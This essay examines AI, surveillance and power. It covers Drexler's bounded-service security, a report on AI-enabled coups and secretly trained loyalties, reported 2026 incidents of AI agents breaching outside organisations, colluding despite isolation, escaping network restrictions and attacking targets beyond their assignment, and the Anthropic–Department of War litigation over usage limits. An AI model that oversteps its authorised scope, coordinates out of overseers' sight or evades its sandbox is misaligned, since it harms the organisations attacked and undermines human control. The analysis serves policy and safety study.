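Drexler hopes to get the protection without watching everyone. He would divide security work into tasks with limited purposes and resources. For instance, a service that screens orders for synthetic DNA needs the sequences but not the customers' private messages. Competing systems would check one another's findings, and structured transparency would give officials only the facts they need. If laboratories placed a million DNA orders a year and the screening flagged one in 1,000, officials would examine 1,000 orders without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

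This works if a dangerous project has to pass through a chokepoint, such as a DNA supplier or a chip factory. A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery would have no chokepoint, so Drexler's approach would need something close to Bostrom's tags. How much surveillance a secure world needs therefore depends partly on weapons nobody has invented yet. Buterin's preferred defences, such as clean air and secure software, would reduce the need for surveillance.

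Limiting AI systems to bounded tasks also protects better against a system with its own aims than against a government with bad aims. A dictator could have one service identify the organisers of a protest and another freeze their bank accounts, without either exceeding its task. Rival systems might point out that the orders were illegal, but their warnings would help only if they reached a court or legislature that could stop the dictator. A rule that several parties must agree before anyone opens secret data protects citizens only if some of those parties are independent of the government.

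### Coups without helpers

Would-be dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plot or resign. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this obstacle to seizing power. Automated forces built to obey one leader would not refuse orders, leak plans or resign.

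Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do so is about 1 per cent:

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, the units will probably all obey or all refuse. With the same 80 per cent chance of obedience, the plotters have an 80 per cent chance of getting the troops they need. They may not need a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few units while the rest of the armed forces stood aside.

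Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power, and propose safeguards against them.

| Danger | How it could happen | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him even when he breaks the law | Rules that AI must follow the law and refuse to help with coups; no single person directs enough military AI to stage one |
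| Secret loyalties | Insiders at an AI company train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later uses | Independent audits of models, training data and code; security that holds even against senior executives; several suppliers for military AI |
| Exclusive access | A few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking | Sharing capabilities with several independent bodies; disclosing what models can do and how developers use their computing |

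Having several suppliers gives only limited protection against a coup. If a plot needed systems from four companies, and each system had an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying, all four would obey 41 per cent of the time. The human commanders were a stronger barrier because so many of them had to agree. The rules against helping with coups could make a bigger difference than having several suppliers, because they are meant to lower each system's chance of obeying. If that chance were 10 per cent, all four would obey once in 10,000 attempts.

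Some of these safeguards conflict with other security measures. Restricting the strongest cyber models in 2026 helped keep them from criminals, but it also gave selected companies and agencies abilities that others lacked. A single national project to build superintelligence would concentrate power much further, and Davidson and his co-authors advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Sharing the models more widely would make a coup harder, but each additional organization that holds them is another one that thieves could steal them from.

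### Agents that exceeded their orders

A legitimate commander also needs AI systems that do what they are told and no more. Several systems failed to do so in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found no sign of a grand plan, and thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

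According to OpenAI's own technical report, the attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A general whose drones had attacked another country would need to find out in less than a week.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Later that month, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites during the summer.

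The developers responded mostly by stopping work and tightening controls. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a much wider pause for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

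More capable models do not necessarily follow orders better. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A working security system would have safeguards, so its rate should be much lower, but a very large system would run many more missions. If one mission in 10,000 went beyond its orders, a system running 1,000 missions a day would do so about once every ten days.

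These cases are a warning for Drexler's plan, but they test it only partly. The agents at OpenAI had a limited assignment and were supposed to work separately, yet hundreds of them cooperated in something nobody had asked for. But they all came from one company, while Drexler wants different systems to check one another. He would also limit what each system can reach, and the OpenAI test lacked such a limit, since agents could attack an outside company from it. The equipment around the model has to enforce the limits of its task, because the model may not follow instructions alone.

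### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over who may limit the military's use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the background in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use allowed work such as intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while these terms were in force.

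In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on surveillance and on killing without human control, but gave up most of the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails that existing law doesn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, accused the company of trying to gain a veto over military operations.

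Hegseth's position has a serious argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that could halt military operations would itself have dangerous power. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that he wanted AI to defend democracies, and noted that Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but refused to drop the two restrictions.

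On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

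### Two courts

Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" that might sabotage military systems, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Once Claude was on the department's systems, the company couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what users asked. The government was also still discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

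The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the other law, which covers manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself restrict military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", in a passage quoted by RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

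The appeals court also gave more weight to the department's fears. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court considered it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result, partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. The California court had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

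The appeals ruling left the department free to exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while the California injunction still blocked the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, warning that companies would be afraid to adopt safeguards. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

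### Limits on paper and in practice

Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company might never have learned of a violation. Remote control over Claude would have strengthened the restrictions but also given Anthropic the power that the department feared.

A single supplier has little leverage if its customer can go elsewhere. Even the California court accepted that the department may choose whichever AI company it likes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from. At least one of them, OpenAI, claims to have similar limits. It says its defence contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much these limits constrain the military depends largely on how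 the contracts define those terms and who decides whether the military has broken them.

Models may also fail to follow their developers' rules. Since October, Anthropic has prohibited customers from using Claude to build targeting software. In November the evaluation company Vals AI published tests in which leading models marked military targets in images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 per cent of its responses to satellite images, up from 6 per cent for a model released a year earlier. It marked the school in Minab as a target in 69 per cent of responses when shown the surrounding area, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. The tests show that a written prohibition can have little effect on a model's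 behaviour, though they don't show what military versions of the models would do.

The appeals ruling makes the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* harder to adopt. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and put this limit in government contracts. In principle, this is compatible with a demand for all lawful uses, because a coup is illegal. But a president attempting one would probably insist that his orders were lawful, and the model would have to judge whether he was right. It would be no obstacle to a coup if it always trusted its commander, but it could fail during a real attack if it refused too readily.

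OpenAI supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI. A law would bind every supplier, so the department couldn't avoid it by changing companies. Enforcing it would require someone outside the chain of command with access to the military's records of how it uses AI and the authority to stop illegal use.
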